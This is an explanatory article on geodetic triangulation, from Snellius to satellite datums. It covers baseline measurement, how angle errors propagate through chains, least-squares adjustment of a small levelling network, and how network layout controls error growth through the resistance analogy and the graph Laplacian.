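# Geodetic triangulation and least-squares adjustment: extending a few fixed values through a network of relative measurements

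## Relative measurements and the need for fixed points

In triangulation, a surveyor measures one length directly, measures the angles of a chain or web of triangles built on it, and computes every other length by trigonometry. From the seventeenth century to the middle of the twentieth, it was the main technique of geodesy, the science of the Earth's size and shape and of positions on its surface. Because redundant measurements always disagree slightly, the fieldwork is followed by an adjustment, a computation that finds one consistent set of values. The standard method is least squares.

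Nearly everything a triangulation party records is a relative measurement. An angle, a height difference or a ratio relates unknown quantities to one another without giving any of them an absolute value. Absolute values come from a few anchors, which are quantities whose values the surveyor takes from outside the network and holds fixed, or nearly fixed, in the computation. The fundamental constants of physics form a similar network, since many experiments measure a combination of several constants. This approach interests people who must check AI outputs because they too can verify only a few answers directly and have to judge the rest by how the answers fit together.

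### From one side to the next

Suppose a surveyor has measured the line AB between two hilltops and found it to be 10 km long. A church steeple C is visible from both ends. At A the surveyor measures the angle between the directions to B and C, and gets 60°. At B the angle between the directions to A and C is 50°. The angles of a plane triangle add up to 180°, so the angle at C must be 70°. The sine rule says that each side of a triangle is proportional to the sine of the angle opposite it, which gives

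BC = AB × sin 60° / sin 70° = 9.216 km

AC = AB × sin 50° / sin 70° = 8.152 km

The distance to the steeple has been found without measuring it on the ground. BC now serves as the known side of a second triangle BCD, whose far corner D may be another 10 km off, and the chain can continue as long as there are hills and steeples to sight. Lequeux (2020) notes in *Geodetic Arcs, Pendulums and the Shape of the Earth* that errors accumulate along a chain of many triangles, and that surveyors include some triangles the computation does not strictly need so that they can check the results.

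The line AB is the baseline, which the surveyor measures directly on the ground to give the triangulation its scale. According to the International Federation of Surveyors (FIG) in *Baselines*, every triangulation needs at least one baseline, usually several miles long. Surveyors kept the number small because measuring lengths was so laborious. In the 1790s, French astronomers took 36 days to measure an 11 km baseline near Paris.

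### What angles cannot determine

Angles alone determine the shape of a plane network but not its size, position or orientation. Without a measured baseline, the same angles could describe a network the size of a province or a tabletop. Four numbers therefore remain undetermined: two position coordinates, one orientation and one scale.

The algebra shows why more angles do not help. Give every point coordinates (x, y) and then move the whole network to new coordinates:

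x′ = s(x cos θ − y sin θ) + p

y′ = s(x sin θ + y cos θ) + q

Here p and q shift the network, θ turns it and s enlarges or shrinks it. An angle at one point is the difference between two directions, and each direction depends only on coordinate differences. The shifts p and q cancel when coordinates are subtracted. The turn θ adds the same amount to both directions, so it cancels in their difference. The factor s multiplies both coordinate differences, so it cancels in their ratio, which determines the direction. Every angle in the network therefore stays the same for any values of p, q, θ and s. A network of n points has 2n coordinates, and its angles can determine at most 2n − 4 independent facts about them. Measuring more angles can determine the network's shape more precisely, but it can't supply the four missing numbers, which must come from elsewhere.

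On the curved Earth this is very nearly true, but not exactly. The angles of a triangle on a sphere add up to slightly more than 180°, and the excess grows with the area, so in principle angles give a little information about scale. For a triangle with sides of 30 km the excess is about 2 seconds of arc (a second is 1/3600 of a degree). A surveyor who knew the Earth's radius and measured the sum of the angles to within 1 second would know the triangle's area only to within about 50%, which is too imprecise to set the scale of a map.

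Geodesists use the word datum for the set of choices (position, orientation, scale, reference surface) that turns relative measurements into coordinates. How much a datum has to supply depends on what the surveyors measured:

| Measurements in the network | What they leave open | Numbers to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Angles in a plane | Position, orientation, scale | 4 |
| Angles and at least one length | Position, orientation | 3 |
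| Lengths and bearings from north | Position | 2 |
| Height differences | The height of one point | 1 |

Angles alone leave four numbers in a network undetermined, and the simplest way to supply them is to assign coordinates to two points. Prescott (1981) calls this missing information a datum defect and illustrates it with four points whose movements a survey has to reconstruct. One diagonal has lengthened and the other has shortened, but many sets of displacements fit those changes equally well, differing only by a rigid motion of all four points together. Surveyors traditionally fixed two points, but Prescott observes that this can distort a network with measured lengths, because it also sets the distance between the fixed points and so supplies one number too many.

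### From Snellius to satellites

Writers disagree about who invented triangulation. Linda Hall Library's *Willebrord Snellius* (2023) credits the Dutch mathematician Snellius, who published his survey in 1617. Lequeux credits an earlier Dutchman, Gemma Frisius (1508–1555). *The Struve Geodetic Arc*, a history of a later and much longer survey, also says that Frisius described the principle first, at a time when no instrument could measure angles precisely enough and neither states nor private patrons were interested. The Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe then used the method around his island observatory. Snellius was apparently the first, though, to extend a chain of triangles along a meridian, a north–south line, to find the size of the Earth.

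According to Jordan's *Handbuch der Vermessungskunde*, a German surveying manual of 1895, Snellius started from a baseline of 87.05 rods (about 328 m) and worked up through small triangles to a side of 4,114 m between Leiden and Soeterwoude. His network had 33 triangles. About 30 km to the east, he tied it to another short measured line and obtained two values for one distance, 2,923.3 and 2,934.6 rods, which differ by about 43 m, or one part in 260. Snellius remarked that he had hardly dared to hope for such accuracy.

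Snellius's value for the length of one degree of latitude was nonetheless some 3.6 per cent too small, an error much larger than one part in 260. *A Breviate of Monsieur Picarts Account of the Measure of the Earth*, an early English summary, gives his value as 55,021 toises (a toise is about 1.95 m). The French astronomer Jean Picard, who surveyed an arc near Paris between 1668 and 1670, found 57,060 toises, or about 111 km, which Lequeux regards as the first accurate measurement of the Earth. When Snellius later measured a new baseline, the lengths changed by only 0.4 per cent, so most of the error must have come from elsewhere, perhaps the angles, the latitudes or the conversion between Dutch and French units. Picard used a much longer baseline, 5,663 toises against Snellius's 168 according to MacTutor's *Picard Jean*, and he objected that Snellius had aimed through plain open sights.

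France then extended Picard's arc from Dunkirk to Perpignan. In 1718 Jacques Cassini compared its northern and southern parts and concluded that the Earth is elongated towards the poles, the opposite of what Newton had predicted. Expeditions to Lapland and to what is now Ecuador showed that Newton was right, and a new survey of the French arc showed that slight errors in the old one had led to Cassini's conclusion. During the Revolution, Jean-Baptiste Delambre and Pierre Méchain triangulated from Dunkirk to Barcelona between 1792 and 1798 to define the metre as one ten-millionth of the distance from pole to equator. They also measured a second baseline near Perpignan. Lequeux reports that its measured length differed by 30 cm from the value they computed through all the triangles from Paris. On a line of nearly 12 km, that is about one part in 39,000.

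By then governments wanted triangulation for ordinary maps. *Triangulation* (Edney, 2025) describes how they organised it in tiers. Surveyors observed a primary network of large triangles with great care, which limited the errors in secondary and tertiary networks that they could measure faster and more cheaply. Some chains crossed borders. Astronomers and army officers spent more than 40 years in the nineteenth century measuring the Struve arc, a chain of 258 triangles that runs 2,880 km from the Black Sea to the Arctic Ocean through ten of today's countries. Britain's first national network was a piecemeal collection of observations from 1783 to 1853. In 1935 Ordnance Survey, the national mapping agency, decided to replace it with a single network on a single datum (*A history of the trig pillar*, 2016). The new survey took from 1936 to 1962 and fixed more than 30,000 points.

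Satellite positioning has since made triangulation obsolete for mapping countries. According to Ordnance Survey's *Trig pillars*, the pillar network was accurate to 20 m over the length of Great Britain, while 110 satellite receivers now do the same job with coordinates accurate to 3 mm. Someone still has to choose a datum, and the choice affects every map in a country. The National Geodetic Survey (2024), the agency responsible for datums in the United States, announced that it would replace its existing ones with four new reference frames for position and one for height. Test versions of the core tools came out in September 2026, according to NOAA's *Modernizing the National Spatial Reference System* (2026), and GPS World's *Plate tectonics and NGS's new NSRS terrestrial reference frames* (2026) puts the official change in the first quarter of 2027.

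### Errors and the terms for them

Surveyors distinguish several kinds of measurement error because each must be handled differently. Random error is the scatter that remains when a careful observer repeats the same measurement under the same conditions. Averaging reduces it, so the mean of four readings has half the random error of one. The standard uncertainty of a measurement is the typical size of its error, expressed as a standard deviation, and its square is the variance.

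A systematic error does not average out, because the same cause affects every measurement. If a measuring bar is longer than its nominal length, every line measured with it comes out too short in the same proportion, however often the measurement is repeated. Méchain had a similar problem at Barcelona. Solarić and Solarić (2013), in *The Paris Meridian Arc Length and Definition of the Metre*, describe how he determined the latitude first from the fortress of Montjuïc and later, when war kept him out of the fortress, from a hotel in the city. When he connected the two places by angle measurements, he found that the latitudes disagreed by three seconds, or some 100 m on the ground, which was a serious discrepancy for a survey meant to define the metre. Méchain believed that enough repetition with a good instrument would secure accuracy, and he blamed himself. Solarić and Solarić instead point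 to errors that repetition cannot remove, and to the difference in how the air bends starlight on the hill and near sea level. Méchain told no one about the discrepancy and began altering his figures to make them look more consistent, which Delambre discovered only when he worked through the data later.

A blunder is a gross error, such as a misread angle or a mistyped number. It does not depend on the quality of the instrument, and its size is unrelated to the stated uncertainty.

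Redundancy is the number of measurements beyond those needed to determine the unknowns. Two angles determine the shape of a triangle, so a surveyor who measures all three has a redundancy of one. Misclosure is the amount by which measurements around a loop or figure fail to satisfy a relation that they should satisfy exactly. The three angles of a triangle should add up to 180°, so if the measured angles add up to 180° 0′ 3″, the misclosure is 3 seconds. Without redundancy, there is no misclosure to reveal errors in the measurements.

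An adjustment removes the misclosure by correcting the measurements. Each correction is a residual, the adjusted value minus the measured value. In the triangle just described, three equally good angles would each get a residual of −1 second. If one angle had twice the standard uncertainty of the others, it should be corrected more. A measurement's weight determines its influence in the adjustment and is normally the inverse of its variance, so the poorer angle would have a quarter of the weight of either of the others. Least squares would then give it a residual of −2 seconds and the other two −0.5 seconds each. A residual is different from an error, which is the measured value minus the unknown true value, and a measurement with a large error can still have a small residual.

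### A levelling network with one bad measurement

Heights make a simpler example than triangles because they involve only addition. In levelling, the surveyor sets up a telescope with a horizontal line of sight between two upright graduated staffs, reads both, and subtracts to get the difference in height between the points on which they stand. Our example has four points, A, B, C and D. Point A is the anchor, with a height of 100.00 m from an earlier survey. A crew has measured five differences, each with a standard uncertainty of 0.02 m. The crew does not know the true heights of B, C and D, which are 105, 108 and 106 m.

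| From – to | Measured difference (m) | True difference (m) | Error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A – B | +5.00 | +5.00 | 0.00 |
| B – C | +3.00 | +3.00 | 0.00 |
| C – D | −2.00 | −2.00 | 0.00 |
| D – A | −5.88 | −6.00 | +0.12 |
| A – C | +8.00 | +8.00 | 0.00 |

Only the measurement from D to A is badly wrong, with an error six times its standard uncertainty. The crew cannot see the last two columns, but it can add up the height differences around closed loops, which should come to zero because each loop ends where it began. Going from A to B to C and back to A gives 5.00 + 3.00 − 8.00 = 0, so loop ABC closes. Going from A to C to D and back to A gives 8.00 − 2.00 − 5.88 = +0.12, so loop ACD has a misclosure of 0.12 m. The crew therefore has two heights for D, 106.00 m by way of C and 105.88 m directly from A.

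Five measurements and three unknown heights give a redundancy of two, and the two loops provide those two independent checks. The outer circuit through all four points also fails to close by 0.12 m, but it is the sum of the other two loops and adds no new check. The misclosure alone does not identify the faulty measurement, since an error of 0.12 m in the measurement from C to D would have produced the same two loop sums.

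Neither loop tests the height of the anchor, A. If A's true height were 101.00 m, the computed heights of B, C and D would each be a metre too low, but the two loops would still give 0 and 0.12 m.

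## Measuring a baseline and carrying its length through triangles

If the baseline of a triangulation is measured one part in 10,000 too long, every side computed from it will be too long by the same proportion, and the angle measurements cannot reveal the error. Survey parties therefore spent weeks or months measuring the baseline, usually on flat, open ground.

### Rods, bars and tapes

The oldest method of measuring a baseline was to lay rods of known length end to end along a straight line and count them, but rods change length. The French expedition to what is now Ecuador in the 1730s used 20-foot wooden rods and compared them at least once a day with an iron standard kept in the shade (Dracup, *Geodetic Surveys in the United States*). Wood swells in damp air, which spoiled William Roy's first measurements with rods on Hounslow Heath in 1784. Metal does not absorb water, but it expands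 with heat. According to *The Lough Foyle Baseline* (Cory, 2024), a 4 °F change in the temperature of iron bars alters an eight-mile measurement by a foot, or one part in 42,000.

Delambre and Méchain corrected for thermal expansion by laying a strip of copper along each platinum measuring rod. They read the difference in expansion between the two metals through a microscope and used it as a thermometer to correct the rod's length. Thomas Colby, who directed the survey of Ireland in the 1820s, wanted a bar that needed no correction. He fixed a brass bar and an iron bar, each about ten feet long, together at their centres and joined each pair of ends with a metal tongue. When the bars warmed, the brass expanded more than the iron, so each tongue tilted as it moved outwards. At one point on each tongue, beyond the iron bar, the tilt moved the metal inwards as far as the expansion moved it outwards,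 so the distance between these two points stayed constant.

Colby's crews took these bars to the shore of Lough Foyle in 1827. They lined up as many as six bars on trestles and used microscopes to leave a gap of exactly six inches between neighbours, so that no bar could push another. They then transferred the end point to a fine mark on a heavy iron plate on the ground and began the next set from that mark. In the first season they covered 13,250 feet in 35 days, including tests and repeats, and they finished the eight miles in 1828. A microwave measurement in 1960 came within one inch of Colby's figure, or about one part in 500,000. Some of that agreement may be luck, since the microwave measurement had its own errors.

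In 1834, Ferdinand Hassler, the first superintendent of the US Coast Survey, measured the 8¾-mile Fire Island base near New York with four two-metre iron bars, advancing less than half a mile a day. Dracup puts the average standard error of the three bases measured with this equipment at one part in 200,000, compared with one part in 310,000 for the compensating bars that American surveyors adopted later. For a time, they also used a steel bar packed in melting ice to hold it at a known temperature. Measuring 100 metres with this bar took about an hour, so they used it only to lay out test lengths for faster equipment.

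Tapes and wires were faster to use than earlier equipment, and they became accurate enough when made of invar, an alloy of steel and nickel. An error in temperature affects a measured length in proportion to the expansion of the standard, as Guillaume (1920) explains in *Invar and elinvar*, his Nobel lecture. Working at the International Bureau of Weights and Measures near Paris, he found that steel with about 36 per cent nickel, which he named invar, lengthens by only 1.2 parts in a million per degree Celsius, compared with 10 or 11 for ordinary steel. A survey expedition to Spitsbergen first used it in 1899, according to BIPM's *Charles-Édouard Guillaume*. With 50-metre invar tapes, American parties could measure five miles or more in a day, and Dracup gives their standard error as one part in 675,000 or better.

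Invar tapes can change length even at a constant temperature. Gossett (1959), in *Manual of Geodetic Triangulation*, the handbook of the US Coast and Geodetic Survey, warns that tapes with almost no thermal expansion are usually the least stable and may change length suddenly. Survey parties carried four tapes and compared them on a test line before and after measuring each base. The National Bureau of Standards calibrated the tapes before the first base of a season and after the last.

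### From tape readings to a length at sea level

To measure a base, a party drove stakes 50 metres apart and nailed a copper strip to the top of each. One man held the rear mark of the tape against the last scratch on the copper while another pulled the front end with a force of 15 kilograms, measured with a spring balance. A third scratched the position of the front mark with an awl. The party measured each section of about a kilometre forwards and backwards, and measured it again if the two results for a kilometre differed by more than 10 mm. Reversing direction also cancelled the error of the man with the awl, who tended to see the mark slightly to one side.

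The sum of the tape lengths still had to be corrected to give the length of the base. The table gives the main corrections, with examples that follow Gossett's formulas. Here *l* is the length of a tape, *h* the difference in height between its ends, *S* the length of a section, *H* its height above sea level and *R* the radius of the Earth.

| Correction | Amount | Example | Parts per million |
|---|---|---|---|
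| Temperature | Expansion per degree × degrees above calibration | Invar tape, 10 °C too warm: add 0.5 mm in 50 m | 10 |
| Slope | *h*²/2*l* | Ends differ by 2.5 m in height: subtract 62.5 mm in 50 m | 1,250 |
| Sag | Depends on weight, tension and supports | Tape on three supports: subtract 3.85 mm in 50 m | 77 |
| Sea level | *SH*/*R* | 1,024.5 m section at 237.8 m: subtract 38 mm | 37 |

The slope correction is the largest, and an error in it grows with the gradient. On the tape in the example, an error of 1 cm in the height difference would change the corrected length by one part in 100,000. The sea-level correction is needed because vertical lines converge towards the centre of the Earth, so two hilltops are farther apart than the points below them at sea level. Surveyors reduced all their bases to sea level so they could compare them.

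Temperature was the hardest to get right, even with invar. Gossett reports that on sunny days a thermometer attached to the tape could differ from the tape itself by 3 or 4 °C. Because the tape expands by one part in a million per degree, an error of 4 °C changes the measured length of the base by one part in 250,000. His remedy was to measure half the base while the temperature was rising and half while it was falling, so that the thermometers' lag would cause opposite errors in the two halves.

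Electronic instruments removed the need for tapes and stakes. The geodimeter, which Gossett expected to match invar tapes, measures distance from the time light takes to travel to a distant reflector and back. Surveyors could then measure across a valley or directly between hilltops. They still had to correct the result for slope, height, and the effect of air temperature and pressure on the speed of light.

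### Enlarging a short base

A base of five or ten kilometres is often shorter than the sides of the main triangles, and its ends may lie on low ground with poor views. Surveyors therefore built a small network around it to reach a longer line between better viewpoints. Hassler carried the length of his base on the beach at Fire Island to a line between West Hills and Ruland, two hills on the north side of Long Island, which he called his mountain base. The Coast Survey extended a chain from this line that eventually reached from Maine to New Orleans, 1,623 miles away. Colby used small triangles to extend the Lough Foyle base by computation to a point among sand dunes, where the ground was too broken for his measuring bars.

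When a long side is computed from a short one, the angle opposite the short side has to be small, and an error in measuring a small angle has a large effect on the computed length.

### The error in one triangle

Let *a* be the known side of a triangle, *b* the side to compute, and *A* and *B* the angles opposite them. The sine rule gives

b = a sin B / sin A

Taking logarithms and differentiating gives the relative error of *b*:

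db/b = da/a + cot B·dB − cot A·dA

The first term is the error of the known side, carried over unchanged. The other two are the error this triangle adds, with the angle errors in radians (one arcsecond is 4.85 × 10⁻⁶ radians). A cotangent is zero at 90° and grows without limit as the angle shrinks toward zero, so a one-second error has little effect in an angle near 90° and much more in a narrow one.

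Suppose the surveyor measures all three angles independently, each with standard uncertainty σ. If the raw angles go straight into the formula, the variance that the triangle adds is σ²(cot²A + cot²B). Least squares, however, takes a third of the misclosure from each angle. The error left in *A* is then

dA′ = dA − (dA + dB + dC)/3 = (2dA − dB − dC)/3

with a matching expression for *B*. Each corrected angle has variance (2/3)σ², less than before. The two errors are no longer independent, however, because both contain the same misclosure, and their covariance is −σ²/3. Combining these terms gives the variance added to the relative length of *b*:

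(2/3)σ²(cot²A + cot²B + cot A·cot B)

In an equilateral triangle, cot²60° is 1/3, so the bracket equals 1 and the variance is (2/3)σ². With σ = 1 arcsecond, the relative error is 0.816 × 4.85 × 10⁻⁶, or about 4 parts in a million.

The raw angles give the same figure, since σ²(1/3 + 1/3) is also (2/3)σ². Closing an equilateral triangle makes each angle more accurate but does not improve the ratio of the sides, because the adjustment changes *A* and *B* by the same amount and their cotangents are equal, so the two changes cancel. The third angle is still worth measuring as a check on blunders.

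In a triangle with 20° opposite the known side and 80° at each of the other corners, the cotangents are 2.75 and 0.18, and the bracket comes to 8.06. The relative error is 11.2 parts in a million, nearly three times that of the equilateral triangle. Because variances add, one such triangle contributes as much variance as eight equilateral ones. Closing the triangle helps a little, since the raw angles would have given 13.3 parts in a million.

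This narrow triangle makes the new side 2.88 times as long as the old one, and surveyors need steps like this to extend a short base. Two wider triangles, each with an angle of about 34° opposite its known side, reach the same length with a combined error of 9.2 parts in a million, which is one reason to enlarge a base in stages.

A small angle does little harm if it lies between the known side and the new one. If the 20° angle is there, both cotangents in the formula are those of 80°, and the triangle adds an error of only 1.2 parts in a million. But the new side then runs close to the old one, so the chain hardly advances.

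Surveyors turned this into rules for choosing stations. Douglas, in the US Geological Survey's *Topographic Instructions*, asks for angles from 30° to 120°. Gossett uses a score whose main part is the same bracketed expression in logarithmic form. Higher scores mean weaker figures. A single equilateral triangle scores about 3 and the 20° triangle about 27. The limit for any one figure in the basic American network was 25.

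### From one triangle to a chain

Along a chain, the relative errors of successive triangles add. If the angle errors are random and independent, their variances also add, so the standard uncertainty grows with the square root of the number of triangles. With σ = 1 arcsecond, each equilateral triangle contributes about 4 parts in a million, so 25 triangles give about 20 parts in a million (one in 50,000) and 100 triangles give about 40 (one in 25,000).

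The error in the carried length is proportional to the angle error σ. Dracup estimates that the French angles in Ecuador were accurate to 20 or 30 seconds. At 25 seconds, a single equilateral triangle adds an error of about one part in 10,000, more than twice what a hundred triangles add at one second.

These figures also indicate how accurate a baseline needs to be. The Board of Surveys and Maps (1933), which set common standards for American federal agencies, allowed an estimated actual error of one part in 250,000 or 300,000 in a base of the first order, the most accurate grade. That is 3 or 4 parts in a million, about as much error as one good triangle adds. After 25 triangles, the base contributes almost nothing to the random error of the last side, so a more accurate base would hardly reduce that error.

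### The second baseline

Surveyors measured another side directly at intervals along a chain and compared it with the length computed through the triangles. This check is nearly as old as triangulation. Hough, in *European First Order Triangulation and Its Adjustment*, mentions that Tycho Brahe measured a check base on winter ice. Snellius and, much later, Delambre and Méchain made the same kind of check.

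For first-order work, the Board of Surveys and Maps required the measured and computed lengths to agree within one part in 25,000, after the surveyors had made the angles in each figure consistent. According to Hough, the International Association of Geodesy's standard was the same. By 1959 the Coast and Geodetic Survey had divided first-order work into three classes, with limits of one part in 100,000, 50,000 and 25,000. It reserved the strictest limit for cities, earthquake zones and the testing of military equipment.

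A fixed tolerance limits how far apart the bases can be. After 25 equilateral triangles with σ = 1 arcsecond, a tolerance of one part in 25,000 is about twice the standard uncertainty, and roughly one sound chain in twenty would fail by chance. After 100 triangles, the same tolerance is only one standard uncertainty, and about a third would fail. Gossett recommends a spacing that amounts to 10 to 20 triangles, depending on their shape.

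American surveyors measured angles to somewhat better than one second. Gossett's rules allow an average triangle misclosure of one second, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.7 seconds for each angle if the errors are random. For 25 equilateral triangles, the formula then predicts an error of one part in 70,000. Gossett reports that most of the country's primary chains closed to between one part in 75,000 and one part in 100,000, so the simple theory comes close to the surveyors' results.

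The second base provides a single check on both base measurements and every triangle between them. A difference between its measured and calculated lengths does not show where the error is, and even if the lengths agree, errors in different triangles may have cancelled, as Gossett acknowledges. Agreement in length also does not confirm direction, since a chain can twist while its sides keep the right lengths. Surveyors checked for twist separately by observing the stars at stations along the chain.

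### Random and systematic growth

Random errors in taping a baseline grow with the square root of the number of tape lengths, because they vary in sign and partly cancel. Gossett estimates the random error of marking one end of a 50-metre tape at 0.1 mm. Over a kilometre, or 20 tape lengths, these errors add up to about 0.45 mm, or one part in 2.2 million. If the tape is 0.1 mm longer than its stated length, the error is the same each time and totals 2 mm over the same distance. Over 10 km, the random error is 1.4 mm and the systematic error is 20 mm.

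Gossett also describes a party that measures at 0 °C with a steel tape graduated for 30 °C and does not correct for temperature. The repeated measurements might agree almost perfectly, but each would be wrong by about one part in 3,000.

If the standard bar's length is wrong, every side of the chain is wrong by the same proportion, so the error in metres grows in proportion to distance. A bar that is 10 parts in a million too long causes an error of 1 m over 100 km and 10 m over 1,000 km.

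Angles can have systematic errors too. In a chain of equilateral triangles, for example, the measured angle opposite the known side might always be 0.1 seconds too large and the angle opposite the new side 0.1 seconds too small. The two errors cancel in the sum of the angles, so they cause no misclosure in any triangle. But both reduce the computed ratio of the new side to the known side, which shortens the carried length by 0.56 parts in a million at each triangle.

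| Triangles | Random error, σ = 1″ (parts per million) | Constant bias of 0.1″ (parts per million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| 25 | 19.8 | 14.0 |
| 50 | 28.0 | 28.0 |
| 100 | 39.6 | 56.0 |

In one triangle the bias is a seventh of the random error. After 50 triangles the two are equal, and after 100 the bias alone exceeds the tolerance of one part in 25,000. A second baseline can therefore reveal a bias in the angles that did not show up in any triangle closure.

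Comparing a measured base with its length computed through the triangulation from another base cannot reveal an error in the measuring bar's length if surveyors measured both bases with that bar. Both measured lengths are then wrong in the same proportion, and so is the computed length, so the measured and computed lengths agree as well as they would with a perfect bar. Hassler's Fire Island base agreed to about one part in 100,000 with bases in Massachusetts, Maryland and Maine. Surveyors had measured the Massachusetts and Maryland bases with his apparatus, so those two results support the triangulation between the bases but not the length of his bars. The Maine base is better evidence for the bars' length because the Coast Survey measured it in 1857 with compensating equipment of a different design. Dracup adds that electronic measurements of nearby lines in the 1970s, which did not use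 bars, agreed about equally well.

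## Laying out the network to limit error

A chain of triangles has only one route from its baseline to its far end, so the error variances of all the triangles along it add up. Surveyors can slow this growth by linking each point to several others, so that more than one route connects it to an anchor. The benefit depends only on the layout and the accuracy of the measurements, so surveyors can calculate it from a map before fieldwork begins.

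### The network as a graph

A graph is a set of nodes and the edges that join them. In a measurement network, each node is an unknown value, such as the height of a point, and each edge is a noisy measurement of the difference between two nodes:

zᵢⱼ = xⱼ − xᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the true values and eᵢⱼ is the error. One node is the reference, which in surveying is the anchor. The errors average zero, and the error on one edge is unrelated to the error on any other.

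Levelling fits this model directly. A distance and a bearing from north also fit when measured together, because they give the difference in each coordinate between two points, but a distance alone does not fit. Triangulation fits only roughly. Logarithms turn the ratio of two sides into a difference, but ratios from the same triangle are calculated from the same measured angles, so their errors are correlated.

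### Variance as electrical resistance

In *Estimation from Relative Measurements*, Barooah and Hespanha (2007) studied networks of sensors that can measure their positions relative to their neighbours. They were interested in the best linear unbiased estimate, which has the smallest variance among unbiased estimates that are weighted sums of the measurements. Least squares with the usual weights produces this estimate.

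Suppose we replace every edge with a resistor whose resistance equals the variance of that measurement. The variance of the best estimate at a node then equals the effective resistance between that node and the reference, which is the voltage needed to drive a current of one ampere from one to the other. Resistances in series add, as variances do along a chain. For two resistances in parallel, the inverses add, as the inverses of the variances do when a surveyor combines two independent measurements of the same quantity. Barooah and Hespanha, who extended the analogy to quantities with several coordinates, credit Karp and colleagues with noticing it in work on synchronising clocks.

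Point D in the four-point levelling network shows why this holds. Any unbiased estimate of its height combines routes from the anchor A to D, with weights that add up to 1. At each point in between, the weight arriving must equal the weight leaving, as with electric current at a junction, or that point's unknown height would remain in the result. The variance of the estimate is the sum of each edge's squared weight times its variance. The power dissipated in a network of resistors has the same formula, with current in place of weight and resistance in place of variance. The best estimate minimises the variance, and a real current minimises the power (Thomson's principle), so the weights and the current divide among the edges in the same way. The power dissipated by a current of one ampere is numerically equal to the effective resistance between A and D, and so is the variance of the best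 estimate.

In the example, all five measurements have the same variance σ². Three routes connect C to A: the direct line, with resistance 1 (in units of σ²), and the routes through B and through D, with resistance 2 each. Together they give

1 / (1 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 0.5

so the variance of C is 0.5σ². For D, the direct line has resistance 1. The alternative is to go to C and then on to A, either directly or through B, which gives 1 + 2/3 = 5/3. The two in parallel give 0.625, so the variance of D is 0.625σ². A single direct measurement would have left either point with a variance of σ². With σ = 2 cm, the standard uncertainty is 1.4 cm for C and 1.6 cm for D.

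This calculation estimates how accurate the network would be if every measurement were as good as its stated uncertainty. It does not use the readings themselves, so the result is still 1.6 cm even though the crew's two heights for D disagree by 12 cm.

For larger networks, the graph Laplacian does the same job. This matrix has one row and one column for each node. Writing wᵢⱼ for the weight 1/σᵢⱼ² of an edge,

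Lᵢᵢ = sum of the weights of all edges at node i

Lᵢⱼ = −wᵢⱼ if an edge joins i and j, and 0 if none does

Each row adds up to zero, so L has no inverse. This is the missing datum in algebraic form. If we delete the row and column of the anchor, the remaining matrix L₀ does have an inverse, provided the graph is connected, and

V = L₀⁻¹

is the covariance matrix of the estimates. Its diagonal contains the variances, and the effective resistance between any two nodes is Rᵢⱼ = Vᵢᵢ + Vⱼⱼ − 2Vᵢⱼ. In the levelling example, the rows of L₀ for B, C and D are (2, −1, 0), (−1, 3, −1) and (0, −1, 2), divided by σ². The inverse, in units of σ², is:

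| | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| D | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.625 |

The height difference between B and D, which the crew never measured, has a variance of 0.625 + 0.625 − 0.25 = 1, in the same units.

### How error grows with distance

Along a chain, the variance grows in proportion to the number of steps. In a wide mesh, it grows with the logarithm of the distance, because the current spreads out from the node where it enters. A ring r steps from that node has roughly 2πr edges in parallel, so crossing it adds a resistance of about 1/(2πr), and these contributions add up to a logarithm. In a three-dimensional grid, the number of edges grows with r², so the total resistance approaches a limit.

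For an infinite square grid with the same variance on each edge, Barooah and Hespanha give the approximate variance at a distance of d steps as

(σ²/π)(ln d + 0.577 + ½ ln 8)

At four steps this is 0.956σ², less than the variance of one measurement. The table compares the variance, in units of σ², for a chain and for infinite square and cubic grids.

| Steps from the anchor | Chain | Square grid | Cubic grid |
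|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1.25 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.98 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2.71 | 0.51 |

Irregular networks can follow the same three patterns. Barooah and Hespanha (2009), in *Error Scaling Laws for Linear Optimal Estimation from Relative Measurements*, proved this for infinite graphs, which stand in for very large ones. The graph must be connected, no node may have more than some fixed number of edges, and all the variances must lie between two fixed positive limits. The errors must average zero and be uncorrelated. The growth rate then depends on how one can draw the graph in a space of one, two or three dimensions:

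- A graph is dense in a space if some drawing leaves no empty ball above a fixed size and the number of steps between distant nodes is at most proportional to the straight-line distance between them. The variance then grows at most linearly with distance in one dimension and at most logarithmically in two, and in three it stays below a constant.
- A graph is sparse in a space if some drawing keeps all nodes at least a fixed distance apart and no edge exceeds a fixed length. The variance then grows at least linearly in one dimension and at least logarithmically in two. In three, it stays above a positive constant.

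If a graph is both dense and sparse in the same space, its error grows at exactly the rate for that space. No finite graph is dense in this sense, so in a real network the rates apply to points well away from the boundary.

Networks with the same number of links per point can accumulate error at different rates. Barooah and Hespanha compare three networks in which every point has six links. In a line where each point connects to the three nearest points on either side, variance grows linearly with distance from the fixed point. It grows logarithmically in a flat mesh of triangles and stays bounded in a cubic grid.

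Triangulation stations stand on the Earth's surface and can sight only stations within view, so a national network is at best two-dimensional. In such a network, variance grows logarithmically with distance, which is slow enough for most purposes. Going from 100 steps to 1,000 in a square grid raises the standard uncertainty by only 17 per cent.

### Chains, meshes and cross-bracing

A survey party with a limited number of measurements has to decide whether to repeat some of them or link new pairs of points. Barooah and Hespanha's *Estimation on Graphs from Relative Measurements* describes two networks with the same density of points and four measurements at almost every point. One is a square grid, and the other is a single path that spirals outwards from the anchor, with each step measured twice. Ten grid spacings from the anchor, the variance is about 1.25σ² in the grid. The spiral takes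 about 400 steps to reach that distance, so its variance there is about 200σ².

Variance grows more slowly along a strip of triangles or squares than along a single chain, but it still grows linearly once the strip is much longer than it is wide. A strip of squares ten points wide accumulates variance at about a tenth of the rate of a chain. Widening the strip lowers the rate further, but variance grows logarithmically only in a network that extends equally far in both directions.

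Cross-bracing means adding diagonals to a figure. Without the line from A to C, the levelling network would be a square loop, with a variance of σ² at C and 0.75σ² at B and D. The diagonal halves the variance at C but lowers it only to 0.625σ² at B and D. A second diagonal, from B to D, would bring all three to 0.5σ².

Is the second diagonal the best use of a sixth measurement? A new measurement of variance v between points i and j lowers the variance at a third point t by

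(Vₜᵢ − Vₜⱼ)² / (v + Rᵢⱼ)

with V = 0 for the anchor. A link therefore does most for a point whose error is strongly related to the error at one end of the link and weakly related to the error at the other. It does nothing for a point equally related to both, which is why the link from B to D does not improve C.

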